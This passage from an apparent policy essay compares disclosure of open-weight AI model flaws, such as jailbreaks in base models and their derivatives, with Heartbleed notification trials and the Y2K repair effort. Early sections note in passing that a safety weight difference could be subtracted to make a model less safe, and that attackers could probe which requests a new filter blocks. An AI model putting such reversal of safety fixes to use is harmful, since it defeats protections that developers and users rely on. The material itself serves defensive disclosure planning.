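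The leak calculation helps to reconcile the two positions. Suppose attackers have a 30% chance of finding a flaw themselves during an embargo. The secret then has a 63% chance of surviving if the developers tell ten organisations and a 26% chance if they tell 100, again assuming a 1% risk of a leak from each. If the attackers' chance is 80%, those figures fall to 18% and 7%. Keeping the list short then protects the secret much less, while a longer list still lets more organisations prepare. Developers who agree with Valsorda should therefore tell more organisations, shorten the embargo, or both. For a flaw like PHP's, however, they cannot make the embargo much shorter than the time needed to write a sound fix.

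### Embargoes on flaws in open-weight models

Like PHP's source code, the weights of a flawed open-weight model are already public. Attackers can study them for as long as they like without sending suspicious requests to anyone's server. An embargo can conceal only that the flaw exists and how to trigger it. That may help if the trigger is obscure, but not much if the model simply answers dangerous questions.

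The fix can also reveal the flaw, because anyone who has the old and corrected versions can send both the same prompts and compare the replies. A weight difference like the one Bhardwaj and colleagues used is riskier still. An owner adds it to make a model safer, but someone else could subtract it and perhaps make the model less safe than before. An outside filter reveals less about the weights, though attackers could test which requests it has started to block.

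A developer could compromise by publishing the fix but withholding the prompts that trigger the flaw. This would be more practical than hiding the fix among many other changes in a routine new version. The DNS repair was somewhat like a hidden fix, since it blocked the attack without making the details obvious. But owners of derivative models would not know that the update was urgent, and they have more reason than DNS operators to delay it because they would have to repeat their fine-tuning.

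The owners of derivatives are the hardest group to include in an embargo. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 declared derivatives. If each had a different owner and each owner had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that nobody leaked would be only 23%. Many owners are known only by an account name, so IBM could not easily check who they were, and some might want the flaw to stay unfixed.

OpenAI's three tests suggest a much shorter list. A hub such as Hugging Face can put a warning on thousands of model pages, and it already handles sensitive reports. Companies that run open-weight models for many customers can install a filter. The makers of the two Granite fine-tunes from which 128 others descend could test the fix on their own models and have corrected versions ready. If the developer tells only one hub, one hosting company and these two makers, the chance of keeping the secret is 96%. The remaining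 owners would learn of the flaw when it became public, so the developer should aim to have a portable fix ready for them that day.

An embargo that waited for everyone could also last for months, because owners have to fix derivatives one generation at a time. The leak calculation and Valsorda's argument are both reasons not to wait that long. A sensible limit might be the time the developer needs to test a portable fix on a few important derivatives.

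Most of these difficulties do not arise when the flaw is in the code that loads a model. The code's maintainers can tell the usual distributors early, as PHP's developers did.

### Reporting a flaw in a model's behaviour

Whoever discovers the flaw first needs somebody to report it to. For ordinary software, a researcher can write to the project's security address, and the flaw gets a number in the public CVE catalogue that vendors, scanners and owners can all use to identify it.

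Arrangements for reporting flaws in a model's behaviour are less developed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed three improvements. Researchers would describe flaws in a standard format, so that developers could reproduce them and judge how serious they were. Developers would run reporting programmes that cover a wide range of flaws, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to all the companies it concerns, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

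The last proposal matters most for open-weight models. A flaw in a base model concerns its developer, the hubs that distribute it, the companies that run it and perhaps the developers of rival models. A researcher is unlikely to know whom to contact at each. A coordination centre could keep a list of those contacts and apply the same rules for early notice every time. But more people would then know about each flaw, so the centre would have to pass on reports selectively.

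Company policies still treat the two kinds of flaw differently. OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to technical security flaws in its products, including software that it distributes, but not to jailbreaks or other problems with a model's behaviour, which it asks people to report through separate channels. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that it finds in other people's software. OpenAI has published open-weight models, and under its CVE policy a jailbreak affecting one of them would not get a number. The makers of derivatives would then have no common label to search for, and a scanner that checks software against the CVE catalogue would not alert them.

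## Notifying thousands of owners

A public announcement helps only the owners who see it and realise that it applies to them. To reach the others, somebody has to find out who runs each vulnerable copy and contact them. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) treats this as a separate job from disclosing the flaw to the software's makers. Someone who scans the internet may find thousands of vulnerable machines without learning whom to contact. Heartbleed led to one of the first large trials of such notifications.

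### How Heartbleed exposed a server's memory

In March 2012 the encryption library OpenSSL added a feature called a heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short piece of text along with its length, and the second sends the same text back.

OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single letter and claim that it was 64,000 characters long. The server would copy the letter into its reply, then fill the rest with whatever was next to it in memory. The attacker could not choose which part of memory to read, but could repeat the request as often as they liked. OpenSSL kept no record of the requests. The replies could contain passwords or the secret key a website uses to prove its identity.

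The fix was a short check that discards any request whose stated length is greater than its real length. Owners had to install the corrected version or rebuild OpenSSL without the heartbeat feature, because they could not switch it off in a settings file.

*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular websites were vulnerable at first. At least 44 of the top 100 websites were vulnerable.

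### Who knew before April 7, 2014

Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, had found the flaw by March 21, and Google patched its own servers that day. Cloudflare heard about it on March 31, a day before Google told OpenSSL's core developers. On April 2, the Finnish security company Codenomicon found the same flaw independently and soon reported it to Finland's national cybersecurity centre, which contacted OpenSSL on April 7. Because two groups had now found the flaw, the developers released the fix that same day.

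Some organizations knew in advance, including Facebook and Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies. Red Hat, Debian and a few other distributors had less than a day's warning, and Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none. Durumeric and colleagues think this delayed recovery for those companies' users.

The researchers searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attempts to use the flaw before the announcement. The first attempt they saw came less than 22 hours later.

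### Patching slowed within two weeks

Owners of the most popular sites acted quickly. After 22 hours, only five of the top 100 sites were still vulnerable, and after 48 hours all of the top 500 were safe. Among the top million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable two days after the announcement. By June 4 the share had fallen to 3.1%, with most of the drop in the first two weeks.

A separate series of scans shows the same slowdown. Graham (2014), in *300k vulnerable to Heartbleed two months later*, counted 600,000 vulnerable systems when the bug was announced and about 300,000 a month later. After another month, 309,197 were still vulnerable. Graham concluded that "people have stopped even trying to patch" and expected the number to fall only as owners replaced old machines.

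Some of the later progress came from a handful of hosting companies. Their patching was the main reason the vulnerable share of all encrypted web servers dropped from 4.6% to 2.6% between April 22 and 23. Ten networks had contained more than half of the vulnerable servers.

### Why the patch was only a third of the repair

A website's certificate is a digital document that links its name to a public key. The site keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to prove that it is the real site. Someone who had stolen the private key through Heartbleed could still impersonate the site after its owner had installed the patch. Owners therefore had three things to do:

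1. Install the corrected OpenSSL to stop the leak.
2. Replace the certificate with one that used a new key.
3. Ask the company that issued the old certificate to revoke it, so that browsers that check for revocation would reject it.

Of the popular sites still vulnerable on April 9, about 73% had patched a month later, but only 10.1% had replaced their certificates. This means at least about 63% had patched without replacing their certificates. Of the sites that did replace them, 14% reused the old key, which made the replacement useless, and only 19% also revoked the old certificate.

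Those figures leave out the most diligent owners, who had patched before the first scan. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues tried to include them by working out which servers had ever been vulnerable. They identified 107,712 certificates that owners should have replaced. Three weeks after the announcement, over 73% had not been replaced and over 87% had not been revoked, although only about 10% of affected certificates were still on vulnerable servers. When owners replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed, they left the old one unrevoked 60% of the time. A fifth of those unrevoked certificates would remain valid for at least two more years.

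Seven administrators gave their reasons in an informal survey. Some thought patching quickly was enough, though the flaw had been in OpenSSL for two years by then. Others said the affected servers held nothing sensitive. Revocation also costs money, because browsers have to download lists of revoked certificates. Cloudflare estimated the cost of the extra traffic from revoking its customers' certificates at about $400,000 a month.

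The maker of a derivative model could similarly stop too early, by publishing a corrected version but leaving the flawed files online. People would keep downloading the old files and building new models from them.

### The Heartbleed notification trial

Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues set out to warn the owners who had not patched. Their April 24 scan had found 588,686 vulnerable machines. They excluded devices such as printers and security cameras, which made up 56% of these, because the owners probably had no way to patch many of them yet. They also excluded addresses registered to Amazon and to RIPE, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, because neither managed the machines directly.

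For the rest, they looked up each machine's address in WHOIS, a public register of who holds which internet addresses. Most networks list an "abuse" email address there for complaints, and they found 4,648 of these. The addresses usually belonged to network operators, who sometimes had to pass the message on to a customer.

The researchers randomly divided the contacts into two groups. Group A received an email on April 28 and Group B on May 7, so Group B could serve as a comparison for the first eight days. The email explained the research, listed the contact's vulnerable machines and linked to a repair guide. The researchers counted a contact as having responded once it had fixed at least one listed machine.

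| Time after the first emails | Group A (notified) | Group B (not yet notified) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20.6% | 10.8% | 9.8 points |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 points |

The researchers reported a 47% increase in patching, which is the ratio of the two eight-day figures (39.5 ÷ 26.8 = 1.47). The absolute difference better shows the practical benefit. For every 100 contacts emailed, about 13 more had begun to patch than would have done so anyway, or about one for every eight emailed. About 60 of the 100 had not fixed a single machine. Under the lenient definition, a contact with 200 vulnerable servers could fix one and count as a success.

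Group B caught up after its own email, and about 57% of both groups had acted within a couple of weeks of notification. More than 77% of contacts never replied, but 59% of those had still fixed at least one machine after three weeks.

All seventeen contacts who filled in a survey had known about Heartbleed and taken some action before the email arrived. Most commonly, they had missed the machines on the email's list or did not control them directly. The list was probably the useful part of the email for these owners, because they could not learn from news coverage which of their servers still had the flaw.

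### Whom to tell, and how much to say

A 2016 trial tested which kind of message works best. Frank Li, who had worked on the Heartbleed trial, describes it in a dissertation, *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019). The trial covered three problems: industrial control systems reachable by anyone on the internet, firewalls with gaps for traffic using the newer IPv6 addresses, and servers that attackers could use to flood other machines with traffic. For each, the researchers randomly assigned contacts to different treatments.

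They first varied the recipient. Some messages went directly to the network's abuse contact, some to national computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which help handle security incidents in their countries, and some to the US team with a request to pass them on. Two days after the firewall notices, 9.8% of contacts who were sent a detailed message directly had fixed something, compared with 3.1% when the message went to a national CERT and 1.4% when it went to the US team. The last group did no better than contacts nobody had notified, and Li suspects that the US team never forwarded the messages.

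The amount of detail mattered less. Emails with full instructions led to faster repairs than short ones with or without a link, but the gap narrowed over time and was not statistically significant. Translation did not help. German and Dutch contacts responded better to English, and some recipients said a translated message from an American university looked like a scam.

With the best message, at most 18% of contacts fixed anything within two weeks, about 11 percentage points more than in the comparison group. Many contacts fixed only some of their machines. For the firewall problem, the extra repairs had stopped by the fifth day, and a second message a month later had no measurable effect. The notices about servers that attackers could use for flooding made no difference. The owners of those servers had already received several rounds of warnings and may have stopped paying attention.

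### Where notices get lost

*Make notifications great again* lists several ways a notice can fail. The sender may not be able to identify the right person, and the recipient may overlook, misunderstand or distrust the message. Two trials measured how many notices fail at each point.

For *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites. They tried general addresses such as "info@" and "security@", the contacts listed in the domain register, hosting companies, and CERTs and similar groups. Recipients opened only 5.8% of the reports. Every email bounced for half of the WordPress sites they tried to reach through general addresses. The domain register had no email address for about 19% of sites.

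Intermediaries were easy to contact but often did nothing. Ten of the 18 national CERTs that responded never opened a report. Neither did the five largest hosting companies in the trial, which were responsible for 2,082 of the sites. Other hosting companies overreacted. One threatened to sue the researchers' university, and some told customers to fix the flaws quickly or lose their sites.

Recipients opened 5.8% of the reports. The site was fixed in about 40% of those cases, or about 2.3% of all reports sent.

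The second trial followed emails more closely. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), notified the owners of more than 20,000 sites with one of two problems. Some ran old versions of WordPress with known flaws. Others had accidentally published the folder in which Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, stores a program's whole history, sometimes including passwords. One group of emails contained a small image that loaded from the researchers' server, which showed them when somebody had opened the message. The table follows the Git sites in this group:

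| Step | Sites | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers sent emails | 1,548 | |
| Somebody opened an email | 490 | 31.7% |
| Somebody then opened the full report | 129 | 26.3% |
| The owner fixed the problem | 96 | 74.4% |

Only 6.2% of the sites made it through every step (0.317 × 0.263 × 0.744 = 0.062). Most of the losses came before owners had read about the problem in detail. If every owner who opened the report had fixed the site, the share would have risen only to 8.3%, but it would have reached 12.4% if twice as many had opened the email and then completed the later steps at the same rates.

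The notices did more good than this chain suggests. By the end of the trial, 24.2% of the sites in the group were safe, compared with 13.0% of sites whose owners had received nothing. Of the owners who opened the email but not the report, 24.1% fixed the problem, so a short description was apparently enough for some. Other owners may have read the email with images turned off, so the researchers could not tell that they had opened it.

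Spam filters were one of the main obstacles. Somebody opened an email at only 10.2% of the sites whose mail Google handled, compared with 44.6% of those using Microsoft's business mail service. Digitally signing the messages to prove who sent them did not help, and neither did a friendlier first email without the technical details. More people asked for the report after receiving the friendlier email, but it led to fewer repairs on the Git sites than any other version.

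The researchers then tried phone calls, letters, social media and contact forms on owners who had not reacted, and none seemed clearly more promising than email. But these owners were the hardest to persuade, so we can't infer much about how well a letter works as the first contact.

They also asked 360 owners of WordPress sites why they had done nothing after reading the report. Only 15 replied. Six did not think a repair was necessary, some because they planned to stop using WordPress. Others feared that an update would break their plug-ins, were not responsible for the site's content, or had forgotten.

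### Letters and legal warnings

The strongest results come from a trial about privacy. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) studied 4,754 websites with a configuration error that exposed their owners to legal liability. They randomly varied whether the owner received an email or a letter, who appeared to have sent it, and how it described the problem.

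After the first notice, 44.4% of owners who received a letter had fixed the error, compared with 33.7% of those who received an email and 7.0% of those who received nothing, according to the slides *Effective Notification Campaigns* (Maass, 2021). At those rates, sending nine letters instead of nine emails would lead to about one more repaired site on average.

How the message described the error also affected how many owners fixed it. When it presented the error as a privacy problem, 30.4% did. The share rose to 43.4% when the message cited the EU's data protection law, and to 49.9% when it also mentioned fines. Messages from a university's law researchers did somewhat better than those from computer scientists or a private citizen. A letter from the law researchers that mentioned fines led 60.6% of owners to fix the error, compared with 18.0% for an email from the computer scientists that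 mentioned only privacy.

Maass asks whether letters are worth their cost and whether legal warnings cause too much stress. A sender also can't honestly threaten a fine unless a law provides for one, and often no law does for a flaw in someone else's software.

The next table compares the trials that reported what share of owners fixed a problem with and without a notice. The Heartbleed figures count contacts who fixed at least one machine, while the others count websites. The trials also lasted for different periods. Where the table gives a range, it covers the different kinds of notice.

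| Trial | Problem | With a notice | Without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues | Heartbleed | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Known WordPress flaws | 25.1–26.5% | 23.3% | 1.8–3.2 |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Previously unknown website flaws | 8.6–16.8% | 2.2% | 6.4–14.6 |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Exposed Git folders | 20.4–25.8% | 13.0% | 7.4–12.8 |
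| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Known WordPress flaws | 15.8–17.7% | 14.2% | 1.6–3.5 |
| Maass and colleagues, email | Privacy error | 33.7% | 7.0% | 26.7 |
| Maass and colleagues, letter | Privacy error | 44.4% | 7.0% | 37.4 |

Notices had the least effect for WordPress, where fixes were already available and many sites install them automatically. The owners who had still not updated were probably the least attentive. Notices generally had more effect when owners were unlikely to have known about the problem. But part of the large gain for previously unknown flaws was luck. Nine sites became safe on the same day because the maker of a component they shared had repaired it, and by chance none of them was in the comparison group.

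More recent work has not replaced these results. CISPA's *Large scale vulnerability notifications research* describes a project that checks websites for published flaws and emails the owners instructions for fixing them. The project's public page explains who runs the checks and how to opt out, which might reassure a suspicious recipient. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) goes beyond messages and examines quarantine, which keeps a vulnerable system cut off until its owner repairs it.

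### Reaching the makers of derivative models

All of these trials involved websites or servers. There appears to be no published trial of safety notices to the owners of AI models, so anyone planning such a campaign has to extrapolate from these results.

A developer can try to contact the maker of a derivative on Hugging Face by starting a public discussion on the model's page. Anyone with an account can do this, and can propose a change to the files there, unless the maker has turned discussions off. Unlike an email, the discussion is also visible to people who are about to download the model. Some makers also give an email address on the model card or link to a profile on another site. For makers known only by an account name, there is no equivalent of WHOIS for looking up contact details.

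The developer of the base model may have a better list, because some developers require people to share their contact details before downloading a model. That list would include many makers of direct derivatives, but not someone who downloaded a quantised copy from another account.

The hub is probably the most useful sender because it has an email address for every account and the makers who publish there already know it. A study of hacked websites, cited by Stock and colleagues, offers some evidence for this. Google warned the sites' owners through the tool that many of them already used to manage how their sites appeared in search results. These warnings raised the likelihood of a clean-up by 50% and shortened infections by 62%.

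Senders cannot reach makers who have abandoned their models. Abandoned models are hard to count, because a finished model may need no changes for years. But a small share of models gets nearly all the downloads, so most makers have little sign that anybody uses their work and little reason to maintain it. Evidence from the WordPress sites suggests that active upkeep matters. Among owners who had read a report, those who fixed the flaw had last updated their site's content an average of 60 days earlier, compared with 115 days for those who did not.

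A developer can use the dates on the hub to make a similar estimate. A maker who uploaded another model last week will probably see a message, even if the affected model has not changed in two years. If an account has shown no activity at all for two years, the developer has little reason to wait long for a reply.

IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 declared derivatives. If each had a different owner and they all behaved like the owners of the Git sites, only about nine would open the email, read the full report and fix their model. If every owner opened the email, the number would rise to about 29. The true figures could well be lower, since blocking access to a folder is much easier than repairing a fine-tuned model. IBM could improve its chances by contacting some makers personally, especially those of the two fine-tunes from which most of the others descend, even if that took several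 phone calls.

### What a useful notice would contain

The trials suggest putting the essential facts in the message itself, since many recipients never follow a link. The Heartbleed survey also suggests naming the exact copies that have the flaw, because a company may know about the problem and still have missed one of its models. A notice to the maker of an imaginary model might read:

> Your model *contracts-7b*, uploaded on March 3, inherited a flaw from Example-7B 1.0. It can recommend dangerous doses when asked about combining medicines. Your model card names Example-7B as the parent, and a comparison of the weights confirms this. A corrective adapter is available from Example's official account. On three similar models, it removed most of the dangerous answers but also made the models refuse some harmless medical questions. Please test it on your model, publish a corrected version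 and withdraw the old files. Any quantised copies you have made need replacing too. This notice also appears on Example's security page, where you can tell us if we have made a mistake.

The sentence about harmless questions matters because Han and Takahashi found that a patch can make a model refuse them. Owners who discover this for themselves may remove the fix and distrust the next notice. The request to withdraw the old files is there because many owners replaced a certificate after Heartbleed but left the old one valid. The message should also explain how the developer identified the model, since ancestry tests sometimes flag the wrong one.

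Owners need a way to check that the notice is real. An attacker could easily send a similar message with a link to a harmful file, and people have already downloaded models with trojans hidden in them. The developer should publish the fix from its usual account, list the file's cryptographic hash on its own website, and never ask owners to run a program from an attachment.

A reminder after a week or two seems worthwhile. In the 2018 trial, the first reminder led to more repairs on the Git sites, but the second did not. Owners who have ignored two clear messages are unlikely to act on a third unless the developer gives them a new reason.

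## Giving owners a reason to act

Even an owner who believes a notice has to decide whether the fix is worth the trouble. That decision often depends on what other owners do, and economists have worked out some of the consequences. The Year 2000 problem is the best large-scale example of owners deciding to act, although people still argue about how many of them needed to.

### How separate efforts combine

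The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three cases:

- **Total effort:** reliability depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when many people test the same program.
- **Weakest link:** reliability depends on whoever does least. One unpatched computer can let an intruder into a company's whole network.
- **Best shot:** reliability depends on whoever does most. Only one team has to write a good patch for everybody to be able to use it.

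Suppose a bank and the bicycle shop depend on the same free library. A failure would cost the bank a million dollars and the shop a thousand. If the library's reliability depends on total effort, the bank will pay for testing until another hour costs more than it saves, and the shop will do nothing because the bank's work already protects it. The same happens in the best-shot case. The bank still does less testing than would be best for the two together, because it ignores the benefit to the shop.

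In the weakest-link case, the bank gains nothing by being more careful than the shop, so both make only as much effort as the shop finds worthwhile.

Adding owners helps when total effort matters, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who can do the work cheaply, but it hurts when everyone has to do the work, because the group is also more likely to include somebody who finds it very expensive. If a fix protects people only once hundreds of owners have installed it, each additional owner makes success less likely.

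Varian's results also suggest when owners should be able to see each other's progress. If everyone in a weakest-link group chooses at once, they may all do nothing because each expects the others to do nothing. If they choose in turn and can see what earlier owners did, they reach the best outcome available, because the first owner knows that the next will match a good effort. When the outcome depends on total effort instead, letting owners see earlier choices can make things worse, because the first owner may do nothing and leave the work to the second.

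### When a neighbour's risk becomes yours

Kunreuther and Heal model the weakest-link problem in more detail in *Interdependent Security* (2002). They start with airlines, which could screen the bags they checked in themselves but usually did not screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a transferred bag. Linked computer networks have a similar problem.

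Imagine two companies whose networks are connected. A break-in costs a company 1,000. An unprotected company has a 0.2 chance of a direct break-in, and an unprotected neighbour adds a 0.3 chance of one through the connection. Protection costs 160 and stops only direct break-ins. The table gives one company's expected cost:

| | Neighbour protected | Neighbour unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Company buys protection | 160 | 160 + 300 = 460 |
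| Company does not | 200 | 200 + 0.8 × 300 = 440 |

The 0.8 is there because a second break-in does no further damage, so the neighbour adds to the loss only if the company has escaped a direct attack.

Protection saves the company 200 if the neighbour is protected, which is more than it costs. It saves only 140 if the neighbour is unprotected, which is less than it costs, because the company may suffer the same loss anyway. It is therefore stable for both companies to protect or for neither to, meaning that neither can gain by changing its decision alone. The companies can get stuck paying 440 each when they could pay 160.

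With *k* unprotected neighbours, the value of protection is *pL*(1 − *q*)ᵏ, where *p* is the company's own risk, *L* the loss and *q* the risk from each of those neighbours. With ten such neighbours and *q* at 0.3, it falls to about 6. Kunreuther and Heal assume that in a computer network the risk from a neighbour is no higher than the company's own, so 0.3 is too high for their version. At 0.1, the figure in their example, protection would be worth about 70, still less than half its cost.

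The gain from protection falls much less when harm cannot spread to everyone. A bomb destroys only one plane, whereas a virus can infect every computer on a network. With the same risks of 0.2 and 0.1, an airline would gain 200 from screening its own bags if its nine competitors all screened theirs, and still about 181 if none of them did.

A stuck group can sometimes escape if enough members act together. In a general version of *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther study the smallest group whose decision to protect would lead everyone else to follow. Suppose again that there are eleven linked companies and the neighbour risk is 0.3. If protection costs 160, ten companies have to commit before the last will join voluntarily. If it costs 60, seven are enough, because protection is then worth 69 to each of the other four. Making a fix cheaper therefore reduces the number of owners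 someone has to persuade.

Kunreuther and Heal also consider outside pressure. An airline association could tell its members to refuse bags from airlines that do not screen them. A government could fine unprotected companies or subsidise protection. In the two-company example, a company that had to pay for the damage it passed on would buy protection at any price up to 500, instead of 200. But the neighbour would have to prove where the break-in began, which can be slow. Investigators needed months to trace the Pan Am bomb.

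All of this rests on strong assumptions. The companies are identical, know every risk and cost, and decide once, at the same time, without talking to each other. They care only about average losses. Protection is all or nothing and stops direct attacks completely, and attackers do not move on to easier targets. The calculation also counts only the companies' own losses, although AI models often cause losses to others.

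### Two digits for the year

In the 1960s, computer storage was expensive, so programmers saved space by recording 1966 as 66. Alan Greenspan, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress that he had written such programs and never imagined they would last more than a few years. Many lasted for decades, and programmers kept using two-digit years in new ones.

Storing years as two digits works until a calculation spans the turn of the century. A program that works out ages by subtraction gets 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999 for a child born in 1995. A year later it gets 0 − 95 = −95, and may ignore the minus sign and treat the child as 95. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, reports that payroll software at Berlin's German Opera made this mistake and stopped family subsidies for parents of children born in 1995.

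Programs could also sort new records before old ones or reject a card with the expiry year 00. Some failed years before 2000 because they handled future dates. Others used 99 as a code for the end of a file, or wrongly assumed that 2000 was not a leap year. People worried most about embedded systems, the small computers inside equipment such as lifts, pumps and medical devices, because they were hard to find and often impossible to reprogram.

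Owners who kept their old software had two main ways to repair it. One was to widen the year field to four digits, which removed the ambiguity for good. This was expensive, because they had to convert their stored data and change every system that exchanged dates with theirs.

The cheaper repair, called windowing, kept two-digit years and added a rule for inferring the century. For example, a program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Programmers could easily miss a place that needed the change, and connected companies had to agree on the dividing year. If a supplier's program divided the centuries at 30 instead of 20, it would read 25 as 2025 while the customer's program read it as 1925. The repair also stops working once programs have to handle dates beyond the end of the window.

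Automated tools made repairs far cheaper. According to the final report of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), repairing business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line in 1996, and people expected a shortage of programmers to push this above $4 by 1998. Instead, the cost fell to a few cents per line. For an accounting program of 300,000 lines, the bill would have dropped from at least $300,000 to perhaps $9,000.

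### How the pressure built up

Most owners started late. Thomas cites a May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations in which 70% of computing managers but only 15% of senior managers were fully aware of the problem. Only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit. In May 1997, just 21% of the US government's most important systems were ready, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the GAO, the government's auditors.

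Private auditors got the attention of company boards. By 1997, most audit firms had warned clients that they could not approve their accounts as those of a continuing business unless critical systems would work in 2000. Companies then asked their suppliers for assurances, and those suppliers had to ask their own. Large industries also checked each other. Banks assessed the telephone companies, which assessed the power companies. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy new models.

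In February 1998, President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and put John Koskinen, a former budget official, in charge. The Council had no authority over private companies. It formed more than 25 working groups for industries and public services, each led by one or more federal agencies, and worked with over 250 outside organisations. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, Koskinen recalls that many trade associations resisted at first, because they were used to lobbying and had never organised operations.

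Koskinen also used embarrassment. The Council invited every state governor to send a Y2K coordinator to a meeting, expecting that any governor without one would quickly appoint somebody. Koskinen advised company presidents to ask about progress at every senior meeting, which they could do without understanding the problem. From January 1999, the working groups published quarterly progress reports. The oil and gas industry worried that admitting to being only 40% finished would cause panic. Koskinen argued that people would be more likely to believe a later report of success if the early ones were candid.

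The worst obstacle was legal. Company lawyers feared that sharing test results with competitors would break antitrust law, and that customers would sue if a statement about a product was wrong. Congress responded in October 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited liability for statements made in good faith and eased some antitrust concerns. Large telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and electricity industry leaders held regional conferences on faults, repairs and test methods.

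Regulators made it riskier for companies to stay silent about their Y2K readiness. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees US financial markets, reminded public companies that its anti-fraud rules applied to their Y2K disclosures. It also took action against securities dealers who failed to report their readiness. Visa prepared monthly fines for banks whose systems could not handle cards expiring in 2000.

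Other countries organised through the United Nations, which brought together delegates from about 120 countries in December 1998. Koskinen later told Congress that perhaps half of them weren't sure why they were there. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened two months after the meeting with money from the World Bank. It had no power to give orders, but it linked national coordinators in more than 170 countries, sent them a bulletin about every ten days, and helped late starters reuse other countries' methods.

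By December 1999, the US government reported that 99.9% of its most important systems were ready. Such figures were not always reliable. A consultant cited by Umpleby observed that a manager with ten systems to repair would often report six as done after only signing a contract for the work. But the federal systems had few serious failures when the date changed, which suggests the official figure was not far wrong.

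### What it cost and what failed

Nobody properly recorded worldwide spending on Year 2000 repairs. The Cooperation Center put private spending at $200 billion, while other estimates of the total ranged from $300 billion to $500 billion. The US Commerce Department estimated about $100 billion for the United States, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. The cost looks smaller per organisation. Britain's 100 largest businesses each spent an average of £20 million a year, a small part of their computing budgets, according to The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000).

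Tests before 2000 found some alarming faults. A Swedish nuclear plant set its computers to January 1, 2000, and they shut down the reactor. When Chrysler tried the same at a car factory in 1997, the security system did not let anyone in or out. But faults in embedded systems were rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and only about three of those had a problem.

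After midnight, the failures were mostly brief. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (Willemssen, 2000), testimony from the same government auditors, describes several. The Defense Department lost data from a satellite intelligence system, which returned to full operation on January 3. Warning systems for dangerous winds stopped at eight US airports, in one case for more than two hours. Hospitals and nursing homes received at least $50 million in Medicare payments a day late.

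The most widespread failure involved more than 7,000 small merchants who used the same card-processing software. Its maker had told them in February 1999 that they would need an upgrade, but they had not installed it. In the first days of January, the software made over 470,000 duplicate charges to customers. The card companies withheld payments from merchants who had not upgraded. By January 19, less than two weeks after the card companies had reported the problem to regulators, more than 5,800 merchants had upgraded.

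One British failure did lasting harm. Software used in nine hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages from January 2000, so more than 150 women received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

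### Did all that money need spending?

The economist John Quiggin, who predicted in 1999 that little would happen, argues in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) that most of the spending was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and several governments and advisory bodies warned travellers about countries that seemed unprepared. Yet those countries had no serious disruption, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had done little. Quiggin thinks owners should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest if they failed, a policy known as "fix on failure."

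Quiggin blames incentives for the excess. Managers who recommended waiting would gain little if nothing happened and could lose their careers or a lawsuit if something did, while those who recommended checking everything could always credit the checks if nothing went wrong. Lawsuits were a bigger threat in English-speaking countries, where concern was also greatest. Umpleby describes a British project manager who expected small effects but kept quiet because the project needed top management's support.

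Defenders of the effort reply that the late starters benefited from other people's work. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software makers distributed patches worldwide, which protected customers who had made no preparations. Multinational companies repaired their foreign plants and pressed local suppliers to do the same. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) adds that many countries did a great deal of work in the last two months, switched to manual methods or set their clocks back.

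Quiggin finds the argument about shared work inconsistent, because Italy could not have borrowed others' results if every organisation had to check its own devices. This is a fair criticism of the 1998 warnings. But by late 1999 testers had learned that serious faults occurred in only a few situations, so a late starter could check those and skip the rest. Quiggin then asks why Australia did not wait too. Somebody had to do the early testing, and the countries that relied most on computers had the most to lose by waiting. This is roughly what Varian's best-shot case predicts.

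Italy also did more than its reputation suggests. The Cooperation Center compared countries' 1999 spending per telephone line, to adjust roughly for how computerised they were. Italy spent $97, about half the United States' $195, and probably paid lower prices for the work. Bulgaria, which spent $2, is better evidence for Quiggin's argument, although it presumably had fewer systems that could fail.

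Some failures never became public. In surveys before the date change, over 70% of US companies said they had already had Y2K faults, almost none of which the public had heard about. On the official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, even though reliable news services had reported many in those countries. These hidden failures show that the problem was real, but they also support Quiggin's case, because a fault that a company can correct before anyone notices was probably not worth much effort to prevent.

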